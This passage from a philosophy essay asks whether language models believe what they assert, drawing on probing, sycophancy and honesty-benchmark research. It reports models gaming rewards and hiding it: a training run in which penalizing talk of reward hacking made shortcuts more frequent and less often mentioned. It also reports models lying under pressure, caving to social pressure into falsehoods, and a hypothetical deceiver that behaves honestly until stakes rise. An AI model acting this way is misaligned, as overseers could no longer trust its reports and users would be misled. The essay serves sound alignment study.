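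The existence of Norminsk has no bearing on where Surat is, so the models had no reason to retract their answers. But they had to choose a letter without reasoning first, and nobody told them they had changed their answers. By Bilgrami's standard, the results might only show a lot of lapses.

### Core beliefs under pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put much heavier pressure on models to give up claims that hardly anyone doubts: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They chose these claims because so much else depends on them, though they admit that this is less true of the one about Madrid.

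The researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model merely repeats its training data, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticized its way of arguing, but they never offered evidence against any particular claim. They ran five conversations for each model and claim. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment in at least one of the five.

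All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically after three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to make each of them do so. In February 2026, Sokol and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight newer models. Some of these, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the same appeals, pointed out contradictions in what the user was saying, and let the conversation fail rather than agree. In the supplement to an earlier version of the study, they report that GPT-5.2 gave up none of the five claims, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave up all of them.

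The researchers then pressed the resistant models harder, and those models also withdrew their claims. They usually began by conceding a general point, such as that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data, then agreed that the point applied to the specific claim, and finally withdrew the claim.

Some of these failures are more damaging than others. In one conversation, a user told a DeepSeek model to choose between trusting its training texts and the user. It chose the user and said that the Earth was flat. A speaker who will say this for the sake of a friendship doesn't seem committed to what it said before.

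Suspending judgment after a skeptical argument is different, because the argument is a reason, even if it isn't a good one. Students in their first philosophy class sometimes conclude that they can't be sure they have hands, and we don't infer that they were never committed to the claim that they do. Skepticism can't justify *endorsing* the falsehood, though. A model that can't trust its training data about the shape of the Earth has no better grounds for saying that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues count both responses as giving way and don't report how often each occurred, so we can't tell how many of the failures were endorsements, which are more damaging.

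Sokol and colleagues reply that people can admit they have no answer to a skeptic and still keep their belief. None of the models did this when they gave way. The resistant models kept their answers as long as they had rebuttals and withdrew them when they had none left. The researchers conclude that the models treated even arithmetic as a contested claim.

This is a reasonable argument about *core* beliefs, but commitments don't have to be core beliefs. The man in the ticket office is committed to what he says about the ferry, but he should give it up as soon as he sees a new timetable. The researchers also didn't try their script on people, and some people might also say surprising things after 20 rounds.

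It can also be hard to tell whether a model has really withdrawn a claim. In an example from the supplement, DeepSeek agreed to adopt the user's perspective, but "not as claims about the world outside this conversation". Sokol and colleagues labeled this a surrender, but it looks more like a lawyer accepting for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. The later version of the study excludes explicitly hypothetical responses. GPT-5.2 made the same distinction more clearly when it offered to reason from the premise that the Earth is flat but refused to affirm it as a fact.

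The supplement also contains the cases closest to the repair that Bilgrami's account requires. In these, a model treated its lapse as a mistake and corrected it despite pressure from the user. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution was false. When the user demanded that it say so again without caveats, it refused, explained that its earlier replies had led it to affirm something contrary to the evidence, and held that position for the rest of the conversation. GPT-5-mini also recovered on several claims.

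However, Sokol and colleagues weakened GPT-5.2's resistance by telling it to be "friendly". After long pressure, it withdrew its claim that the Apollo landings happened and, when pressed for a probability, settled on 50%. They infer that its firmness was a rhetorical tool and didn't come from a stable view of the world. They may be right, but they tested only one model and one claim. Also, if commitments belong to the character that a model plays, telling it to be friendly might create a new character, who isn't bound by what the old one said.

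### "Commit" as engineers use it

Researchers who build and test models often write about "committing" to an answer. Readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about whether a model is bound by what it says.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and say how confident they were. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain and reply "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

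Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probabilities that models gave to the answer options showed no such difference on average. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that reasoning models' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right, at 0.57 on the same scale.

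A difference like Kumaran's can arise even when confidence is an honest and accurate estimate of being right. If a student answers an exam question whenever she feels at least 70% sure, her confidence predicts exactly which questions she will answer, but it can't predict exactly which ones she will get right.

To test this explanation, Kumaran took the stated confidence of four models that don't write out their reasoning and removed the part it shared with the probabilities of the answer options. The remainder still predicted whether a model would commit (median 0.64) but not whether it was right (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand behind an answer, apart from the evidence for it.

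But mistaken beliefs could produce the same pattern. If the student is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, her certainty will lead her to answer the question even though she is wrong. Kumaran accepts that a confidence rating needn't be accurate to count as confidence, so we can still treat the ratings as signs of what a model believes. The finding does mean that Priya shouldn't take "I'm 90% sure" as a 90% chance of catching her ferry.

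In this experiment, committing to an answer means only giving it. Kumaran didn't test whether the models would defend or correct the answers they gave. A model could give every answer it was sure of and still withdraw each one at the first objection.

Other researchers use "commit" for the point at which a model's answer becomes fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, decide such things as whether the sum of four numbers was even. It had to write several lines before giving its verdict. After each token, they calculated how strongly it would favor "yes" over "no" if it gave the verdict at that point:

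δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model counts as committed from the first point at which δ favors its eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88%, and never favors a different answer afterwards. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before anyone could read the answer in the text. It also committed early to wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues say they are measuring a preference between specified answers, not belief in general.

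A model can't break a commitment of this kind, because if it switches from "yes" to "no" before the verdict, by definition it wasn't yet committed to "yes". By contrast, someone bound by a claim can always fail to live up to it, as Ana does when she runs for the bus.

The two kinds of commitment can also begin at different times. The chatbot's answer may have been fixed several words before it appeared on Priya's screen, but that alone wouldn't create an obligation. For Brandom, the chatbot would undertake its commitment by telling Priya that the ferry leaves at 9:40, because that is when she can start to hold it to the claim. Bilgrami would allow an earlier commitment, but only if the chatbot was already prepared to accept criticism, which δ doesn't measure.

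## When unasserted information guides what a model does

Omar is organizing a dinner for police officers and asks a language model whether Sting is an officer. It answers "yes". He then pastes in a list of forty possible guests, including Sting, and asks the model to write invitations for the officers. It doesn't write one for Sting. It suggests Sting when Omar needs someone to play after the meal, but suggests other people when he wants a guest who can talk about life on patrol.

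Apart from the "yes", everything the model does makes sense if it takes Sting to be a musician and not a police officer. Suppose a probe finds this content in the model's activations, and changing it changes the invitations. On the assertion view, this representation, which contradicts the model's answer, is still only information the model uses and not a belief.

Many philosophers would reply that using a representation in this way is just what believing it amounts to:

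1. We attribute beliefs to explain and predict what someone infers and does, given her goals.
2. The contrary representation explains the model's invitations and suggestions in the way that a belief that Sting isn't a police officer would.
3. A state that does this work is a belief.
4. So the model believes that Sting isn't a police officer.

If this is right, calling the representation "information" changes only the word. Omar would predict the same guest list whichever word he used.

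Premise 3 is a form of functionalism, the view that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers apply this idea to models by listing what beliefs characteristically do and checking how far a candidate state does the same. The contrary representation can't do everything on the list, because a belief also tends to make its holder assert it when asked. But Helen's hidden state also lacks this tendency, and Bilgrami and Coliva would both still call it a belief.

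Premise 2 is true of Omar's model only because we supposed it was. For real models, researchers have to find out.

### What a belief-like representation has to do

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The better a representation meets each of them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. None of the criteria requires the model to assert anything.

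A representation is accurate if what researchers decode from it is mostly true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The idea is that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. The contrary representation is right about Sting, but the probe would also have to be right about many other people's jobs. Even then, it might track something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether a claim is easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that correctly classified more than 80% of a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

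Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together. In the running case, the probe assigns a probability of 0.1 to the claim that Sting is a police officer. It should therefore assign about 0.9 to "Sting is not a police officer", and no more than 0.1 to "Sting is a police officer and Paris is in France". Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the probability.

The model's "yes" doesn't count against the coherence of the representation, because the coherence criterion compares the probe's results only with each other. But one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for the criterion is that a coherent model views the world in roughly one way. Omar's model doesn't view Sting in one way, even if its activations are coherent. That is a reason to doubt that the model has a single belief about him, but it doesn't support the assertion view.

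Uniformity means the same decoding method works for different subjects, so a probe fitted to sentences about cities should also work on the sentence about Sting. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this criterion on practical grounds, since a representation that took a different form for every subject would be hard to find and use. They accept that a model might track truth differently for different subjects and would then have beliefs in some sense. So if the probe worked only on claims about musicians, that alone would be little reason to deny that the model believes Sting isn't a police officer.

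The criterion that matters most for the objection is use, meaning that the representation has to help determine what the model writes, as a belief would. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was using the representation. Similarly, they could push the contrary representation toward "Sting is a police officer" and see whether Sting gets an invitation.

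Some tests of use measure only how a model answers true-or-false questions. Marks and Tegmark, for example, altered activations that seemed to encode truth and measured the effect on the probabilities of "True" and "False". Omar would learn little from a test like this. If altering the representation raised the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.90, he would know that the original representation had been making that answer less likely, but not whether it had affected the guest list.

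### Whether models have such representations

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained probes on the activations passed between layers and on individual attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

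This makes premise 2 more plausible, because it suggests that large models have representations of truth that affect what they do. But the result is general, and a representation might still lose its influence in the exceptional cases where a model asserts the opposite of what it represents.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) deliberately created conflicts, using two models that are now old, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In one example, the prompt cites the BBC as saying that France's capital is New York, then asks for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it answers.

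To see which answer was on the model's mind, so to speak, the researchers copied its activations into a separate run of the same model. There they replaced the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the model continued the text. If the continuation mentioned Paris, Paris counted as present in that activation. The dominance of an answer is the share of activations in which it is present, and the researchers compared the two answers by subtracting:

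D = dominance(right answer) − dominance(wrong answer)

On factual questions, Gemma's median D was 0.45 when the prompt didn't suggest a wrong answer. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in passing, and to −0.35 when the prompt stated it as a fact. For Llama, the figures were 0.61, 0.49 and 0.21. Both models moved further toward the wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post.

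Yalon and colleagues then tested whether dominance affects the answer. They took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it at intervals while the model reasoned. They counted the intervention as a success if it moved the difference between the two answers' scores in the intended direction, even if the model still gave the same answer. It would succeed half the time by chance. The table gives the success rates for the factual questions and for a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to.

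| Model and task | Strengthening the wrong answer | Strengthening the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, facts | 85.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama, facts | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemma, pronouns | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama, pronouns | 82.6% | 71.4% |

So content that a model doesn't assert can influence its choice of answer, but it is less clear that this content is a belief. Gemma's median D was −0.01 when it was prompted to trust its own knowledge over the user's, but −0.49 when it was prompted to treat the user as absolutely authoritative. Someone who agrees to play along with a friend's mistake will also have the mistake in mind when she answers, without believing it. Dominance may therefore measure which content a model uses to answer, which is closer to what Cohen calls acceptance. In most cases, unlike the one about Sting, the dominant answer also matched the one the model gave.

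Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models can identify which content is dominant. They showed a model 30 questions, each labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been in its activations. Without explaining the labels, they asked it to label new questions. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time on the factual questions and Llama 46% to 54%, but Llama did hardly better than chance on the pronoun questions. When the researchers injected the wrong answer into Gemma's activations without changing the question's text, Gemma reported a high level of that answer on 47% of questions, up from 17%.

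This suggests that models have some access to content they don't assert, which is one of Stich's marks of belief. But the access is weak, and a model that labels its own activation "3" is attributing a state to itself, as Moran's patient did, rather than avowing a belief.

### Choices that a model explains wrongly

Omar could also ask the model *why* it chose certain guests. Its answer might leave out what actually mattered.

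Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with simple decisions. In one set, a model compared two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking it. The model had to choose the drug that would do most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Two other sets used the same structure for public policies and software. The paper tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 14B, each in two versions, one with more reasoning and one with less.

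From a model's choices on 400 problems in each set, Freedman and Toni estimated how heavily it weighted each attribute. They assumed that

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the difference between option A and option B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is the weight of that attribute. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for how well patients keep to the treatment, and that β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and safety but two levels worse on the third attribute, and the drugs are equally durable. Multiplying each weight by its difference gives contributions of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.8, which add up to 1.7, so the model should choose A about 85% of the time. Efficacy makes the largest contribution, so it is what Freedman and Toni call the driver of the choice, and an answer of "safety" from the model would be wrong.

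On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were near ties. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of cases where they were furthest apart. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models hardly ever named it, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

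The formula might be wrong about what drove a choice, so in some settings Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute and asked the model again. They found 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the one the formula identified. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The formula usually better identified what would change the choice, though the attribute the model named often mattered too.

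These results do little to undermine Bilgrami's view. "Safety mattered most to my choice" is a claim about what caused the choice, and he gives people no special authority over claims about causes. Ben could be fully committed to his clock being right and still misjudge why he catches his bus. The model may even believe that safety mattered most, as the assertion view implies, and be mistaken.

These weights count somewhat against the idea that whatever a model leaves unsaid is mere information. The prompt fixed the goal, so the weights amount to a view about which attribute does most for patients. The model acts on this view across many problems, and its stated reason doesn't fully reveal it. Freedman and Toni call the pattern a weak, "superficial" belief, confined to decisions of this kind, and they don't show that it connects to anything else the model takes to be true about drugs.

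### Whether changing what a model writes changes what it believes

If a model's beliefs depend on what it says, developers might be able to change those beliefs by changing what it says. Google reported on a case where training put pressure on what a model said.

Reward hacking is earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A model might write code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took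 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

If the shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, as their signs did, most of the 61% change was in how much the model wrote about them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned about 89. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned about 80. The number it admitted to would therefore have fallen by only a tenth, but the number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46.

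Suppose a hospital fines its night staff whenever they write "round skipped" in the log. The staff write it less often but skip as many rounds as before. Nobody would conclude that they had stopped believing they skip rounds.

The comparison assumes that the model represented its shortcuts *as* shortcuts. It could have learned to write a certain kind of code without representing anything about that code, much as people pick up bad habits without noticing. The measurements that Cheng quotes concern the model's reasoning and solutions, not its activations, so they can't rule this out. The model also didn't deny taking shortcuts; it just didn't mention them. On the assertion view, a contrary representation is mere information when the model asserts the opposite, and a model that doesn't mention its shortcuts hasn't asserted anything about them.

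We can close that gap by supposing that someone then asks the model whether it took a shortcut, and that this kind of training has made it answer "no", though the developers never meant the training to deceive anyone. That answer would count as sincere on the definition the assertion view relied on. On that view, then, the model would believe it had taken no shortcut, even if it had planned one in detail and the plan was still in its activations. Developers could also remove its belief that it cheats just by punishing it for saying so, without changing how it cheats.

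A defender of the assertion view could tighten the definition of sincerity so that an answer doesn't count as sincere if training rewarded it whether or not it was true. That seems sensible, but then we can't tell which answers express beliefs without looking at how training produced them.

Training that changes what a model says sometimes also changes what it represents. Training on Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents mostly had this effect, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play training hardly did. A functionalist would say the documents are more likely to have changed the model's beliefs, and would want to know whether its plans had changed too.

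### What a commitment theorist can reply

A commitment theorist could accept that the contrary representation explains Omar's guest list but deny that it does so in the way a belief would. Information explains many things without being a belief. An autopilot makes a plane climb because the altimeter reads low, and the measurements that Stich called subdoxastic explain why people see some dots as closer than others. On this reply, a *rational* explanation gives the agent's own reason, which she could offer when asked and would then have to defend. The model can't offer "Sting isn't a police officer" as its reason for leaving Sting out, because it has just told Omar that Sting is one.

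The difference is real, but the contrary representation still isn't in the same class as the altimeter's reading, which has only one use. Omar's model can use the content about Sting for invitations, music or speakers, depending on what Omar wants, and combine it with whatever else is on the list. In each case the result is a sensible way to achieve the goal, provided that Sting isn't a police officer. We explain Helen's refusals to travel in the same way, although she would reject the explanation. If only reasons that an agent would accept as her own could rationally explain her actions, nothing would rationally explain why Helen keeps track of where the hospitals are, which is hard to accept.

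Another reply is that people also act on information they don't endorse. Suppose a man moves his kitchen bin across the room, and for a week he keeps dropping teabags on the floor where it used to be. He is acting on the old location, but he doesn't believe the bin is still there.

This is a good reason to reject a crude version of premise 3, on which any state that guides action is a belief. But we are sure the man doesn't believe the bin is in its old place partly because the old location affects so little of what he does. He doesn't direct visitors to it or sweep around it, and he is surprised every time a teabag hits the floor. If he directed visitors there and swept around the spot while insisting that the bin had moved, we would start to wonder what he believed, even if he never dropped a teabag there. So a functionalist can agree about the man and still say that Omar's model believes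 Sting isn't a police officer.

The reply may be right about many actual models. Mendozza and Søgaard found that altering representations of truth changes behavior, Yalon and colleagues measured effects on a single answer, and Freedman and Toni studied one narrow type of decision. A better test would alter the representation in cases where a probe contradicts a model's straight answer, then measure the effect on tasks that don't ask for that answer. If only the probability of "yes" changed, it would be reasonable to call the representation mere information. Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case was enough, which suggests that widespread conflicts may be uncommon, at least in the areas they studied.

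But suppose the test finds what we imagined in Omar's case. The commitment theorist's most natural reply is that the model has a second, dispositional belief, which is what Bilgrami and Coliva say about people. On this view, the model is committed to Sting's being a police officer, if it can commit itself to anything, but is disposed to act as though he isn't.

Omar might then ask why Sting has no invitation, and the model might reply, "He's a musician. I was wrong to say he was a police officer." As with Helen's admission that she had thought since March that she was ill, it is simpler to say that the model already believed Sting was a musician, in the dispositional sense, and has now committed itself to that belief.

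This reply gives up the second half of the assertion view's claim that the model carries the contrary content *and doesn't believe it*, because a dispositional belief is a belief. If the defender responds that the model doesn't believe it in the commitment sense, functionalists can agree, because they never said that the model had committed itself to that content.

She could instead insist that only commitments are beliefs, but the objection challenged that premise, and Bilgrami doesn't accept it. If the contrary representation in some model turns out to be mere information, that will be because it does too little to be a belief, not because the model said "yes".

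## What happens to lying and honesty if assertion fixes belief

When Robin told the caretaker that the side gate was closed, she lied, because she believed it was open. Philosophers generally agree that a liar asserts something she believes to be false. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that language models believe whatever they assert:

1. To lie is to assert p while believing that p is false.
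2. A model that asserts p believes p.
3. A contrary representation inside the model is not a belief.
4. So a model that asserts p has no belief that p is false, and can't be lying.

The collapse objection is that if assertion fixes belief, there is no difference between lying and making a mistake. Every model would be honest, however badly it misled people, and nobody would need to test a model to know it was honest. If a model answered "yes" to a question about Sting for one person and "no" for another, it would only have changed its mind.

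The objection depends on both halves of the assertion view. If a model could believe both p and not-p, as Bilgrami thinks Helen does, it could still assert something it believes to be false. But some philosophers count an assertion as insincere if the speaker merely lacks the belief that it is true. On their definition, premise 2 alone rules out lying.

Theories of human belief avoid the collapse by covering only sincere avowals, as Bilgrami's does. The assertion view has the same restriction, but its defender must explain what makes an answer sincere. She can't say that a sincere answer matches a belief hidden inside the model, because the hidden belief would then determine what the model believes, and the answer would only report it.

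Our working definition of a sincere assertion is a straight answer that nobody meant to be deceptive, which excludes lies that somebody ordered. If a concert promoter tells the model to pass Sting off as a policeman, its "yes" to "Is Sting a policeman?" isn't sincere. But if a model started deceiving people for purposes of its own, without anyone intending it to, all its lies would count as sincere. If sincere assertion fixes belief, the model would also believe them.

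### Lying as committing oneself to a falsehood

Some philosophers define lying itself in terms of commitment. Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, discusses a doctor whose dying patient asks whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died. If she says "He's fine," she lies. If she says "I saw him yesterday and he was fine," she only misleads. On Viebahn's definition, a speaker lies if she meets four conditions:

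1. She performs a communicative act with p as its content.
2. She intends to communicate p to the other person.
3. She commits herself to p.
4. She believes that p is false.

The doctor's two answers differ on the third condition. In Viebahn's sense, committing oneself to p means taking on a responsibility to defend the claim that one *knows* p. If the doctor gives the first answer and someone asks how she knows that the son is fine, she can't consistently dismiss the question. She can if she gives the second, because she never claimed that he is fine.

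Pepp (2022), in *What Is the Commitment in Lying*, argues that this account of commitment doesn't adequately explain the commitment a liar makes, and Marsili and Löhr (2022), in *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, object to its reliance on what a speaker can consistently deny. These objections matter for where lying ends and misleading begins, but the collapse objection depends on the fourth condition.

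If belief is commitment, the third and fourth conditions require a liar to be committed both to p and to its negation. Coliva thinks nobody can knowingly have contradictory commitments, so only people who hadn't noticed the contradiction could lie. That can't be right, since the doctor knows she is lying.

A defender of the assertion view should reply that "commitment" has two meanings. In Viebahn's sense, the doctor takes on a responsibility just by speaking. Bilgrami also requires a readiness to accept criticism and do better, which the doctor presumably lacks. A lie would then be an assertion that creates the responsibility without the readiness. This is a reasonable account of the doctor, but it gives up the idea that asserting something is enough to make it a belief.

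Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, also defines assertion partly by commitment. He thinks a speaker who commits to a claim becomes responsible for giving reasons if someone challenges it, and liable to social sanctions if it turns out to be false. In his view, lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. A robber who knows the police have him on camera is still lying if he denies being at the scene just to get a lower bail. Marsili also doesn't require the speaker to believe outright that the claim is false, only to be more confident that it is false than that it is true.

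By this standard, whether the model lies about Sting depends on how we measure its confidence. Hofweber's formula gives the model a credence of 0.78 that Sting is a police officer, so its "yes" is sincere. The probe puts the probability at 0.1. If that number is the model's real confidence, its "yes" is a lie, assuming the model can make assertions at all.

Marsili also describes a dispute about groups that is much like the collapse objection. On some theories, a group believes whatever its members agree to accept as its position. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a group could then avoid ever lying by accepting any convenient falsehood. Suppose the board of a toy company knows that its paint is toxic but votes to accept that it is safe. On these theories, advertisements calling the paint safe would be sincere. Liam Kofi Bright replies that such a concept of group lying might still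 be useful for some explanations. Someone could defend the assertion view in the same way, but they would have to say what the new concept explains, and people who ask whether a chatbot is lying to them usually want to know something else.

### Whether the model accepts criticism

Bilgrami's condition is the natural first test of sincerity, since it depends on what the speaker would do and not on a hidden belief. Omar's model said that Sting was a police officer but didn't invite him to the police dinner. Suppose Omar points this out. If the model says it should have invited Sting and writes the invitation, its assertion was sincere and leaving him out was a lapse. If it sees nothing wrong, or keeps making excuses, the assertion was insincere. If the model also meant Omar to rely on the assertion, we could call it a lie.

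A model trained to apologize would pass this test whatever it had said. Omar can partly guard against this by also complaining about something the model got right, such as inviting a real police officer.

A consistent deceiver is harder to catch. Suppose Vera is a spy who claims to have grown up in Leeds. A friend notices that Vera has never heard of a well-known street there. "How embarrassing," Vera says, and she studies a map that night. She has accepted the criticism and done better, but only to protect her cover story.

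Bilgrami can say that Vera is only ready to keep up appearances, not to live up to a commitment. That is true, but the friend can't tell which by observing what Vera says and does in front of her. If we appeal to Vera's belief that she grew up somewhere else, we are relying on the hidden belief that the test was meant to replace. We could ask whether her "How embarrassing" was sincere, but then we need another test of sincerity.

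### Whether the answer changes under pressure

Another test compares what a model says when it has an incentive to mislead with what it says when it has none. *The MASK Benchmark* does this on a large scale. It infers a model's beliefs from its consistent answers to neutral questions, and counts the model as lying if it contradicts those beliefs under pressure.

The benchmark has 1,000 public examples and 500 private ones. Each contains a claim known to be true or false and a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which tells the model that it works in customer service for Apple and should protect the company's image. A customer then asks whether outside investigations have linked Apple to forced labor, and demands a yes or no.

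The procedure for a yes-or-no claim has four steps:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt.
2. Without the pressure, it answers a direct question about the claim three times, then two related questions.
3. Another language model works out which side of the claim each answer supports. If the neutral answers conflict, the first model counts as having no belief.
4. A program compares the belief with the answer under pressure. If they differ, the model lied.

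On 150 examples, the automated verdicts matched verdicts based on human labels 86.4% of the time. The definition of lying also requires an intention to make someone believe the statement, but the procedure doesn't check for this. The prompts describe situations where a false answer would plausibly mislead someone.

Defenders of the assertion view can use MASK's approach to say that only a model's answers to neutral prompts fix what it believes, so its other assertions can still be lies. On this view, if the model says "yes" about Sting when the promoter wants it to and "no" when anyone else asks, it lied for the promoter. If it says "yes" in both cases, it was honest, whatever the probe's result.

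The model in the running case might not count as believing anything about Sting, though. It says "yes" with a probability of 0.70, so if we ask three separate times, all three answers will be "yes" only about 34% of the time. Usually the answers will conflict, and the model will then count as having no belief that it could lie about under pressure.

The benchmark doesn't always use neutral answers. In 27% of the private examples, the instructions give the model facts that the user doesn't see and encourage it to tell the user something else. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page says these examples have no neutral questions because the facts are already in the prompt. In effect, the benchmark treats information the model has received as its belief, even if the model never asserts it. This seems sensible, since an employee who reads that a product is faulty and tells a customer that it's fine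 is lying. But it's the opposite of what the assertion view implies.

It can also be unclear whether a model has asserted anything. Some prompts ask it to continue a draft containing a falsehood, such as that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a lie detector that treated extending such a claim as asserting it. In 11 of its 13 false alarms on these examples, the benchmark's judge had found that the model made no commitment. Finishing someone else's speech doesn't make a ghostwriter believe it, so the judge's verdict seems more plausible, at least when it's clear whose draft it is.

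### What the latest scores show

In the original experiments, published in March 2025, no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Newer models have done much better. By October 2026, the highest honesty score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests from spring 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

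Progress hasn't been uniform. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score of 88.3%, but only about 45% to Code World Model and the other models it compared. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more likely to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to. If every assertion fixed a belief, Anthropic couldn't have found this, because the model would have come to believe whatever it asserted.

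The honesty score on the leaderboard is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie:

honesty = 1 − P(lie)

Evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief therefore raise the score. Scale Labs says these make up about 25 to 35% of responses.

If a model answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, its three direct answers would agree a quarter of the time, and both related answers would fit them in a quarter of those cases. It would therefore count as having a belief in one example out of 16. Its answer under pressure would contradict half of these beliefs, so it would count as lying in one example out of 32 and get an honesty score of about 97%. On the examples that work this way, it would match the best models on the leaderboard.

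Real models are far more consistent than this, but a developer could still improve a model's score by making its neutral answers less stable. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also uses a normalized score, which counts only cases where researchers can identify the model's belief. The coin-tossing model would get 50% on that score, which describes it better.

Neither score would catch Vera, who says that she grew up in Leeds whether or not anyone is pressing her and so, by this test, believes it. Hofweber and his co-authors avoid the problem by limiting their account of credence to models that can't lie, but a test of honesty has to cover models that can. MASK would also miss the doctor's second answer, because it covers only outright falsehoods.

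A good MASK score also doesn't show that a model can't deceive people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a social game as the impostor, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence, since there were so few models and the game is so different from MASK, but it fits with MASK measuring whether a model lies under certain pressures, not how well it lies.

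Another of the benchmark's results is more encouraging. After GPT-4o, now an old model, had answered the pressure prompts, researchers took it out of its role and asked whether what it had said was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. This is some evidence that GPT-4o could tell its lies from its honest answers, since a model that confessed to everything would have matched only the lies.

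### Whether the model acts on its answer

A liar usually still has to rely on the truth when he acts. A man who sells a car with bad brakes won't drive it down a mountain, however often he says the brakes are fine. So we could call a model's answer sincere only if the model then reasons and acts as though the answer were true. By this test, Omar's model was insincere about Sting, because it left him off the guest list and suggested him as the entertainment.

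This test is too strict. Ana warns visitors that her clock is fast and then runs for the bus as though it were right, but she isn't lying to them. We can distinguish her from the car seller by combining this test with Bilgrami's. We first look for actions that conflict with the answer. Then we point out the conflict and see whether the speaker's later actions change, including ones she doesn't expect us to check. Ana would try to stop running for the bus once we pointed out the conflict, though she might still do it the next day.

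Even the combined test can miss a careful deceiver. Vera might live as a woman from Leeds for 20 years, visiting her supposed old school and correcting every slip, until her government sends her an order. Her behavior wouldn't reveal the lie until then. A model could likewise act on a false answer in every test and abandon it once something important depended on the truth. Before that happened, a probe might provide the only evidence that the model didn't believe its answer.

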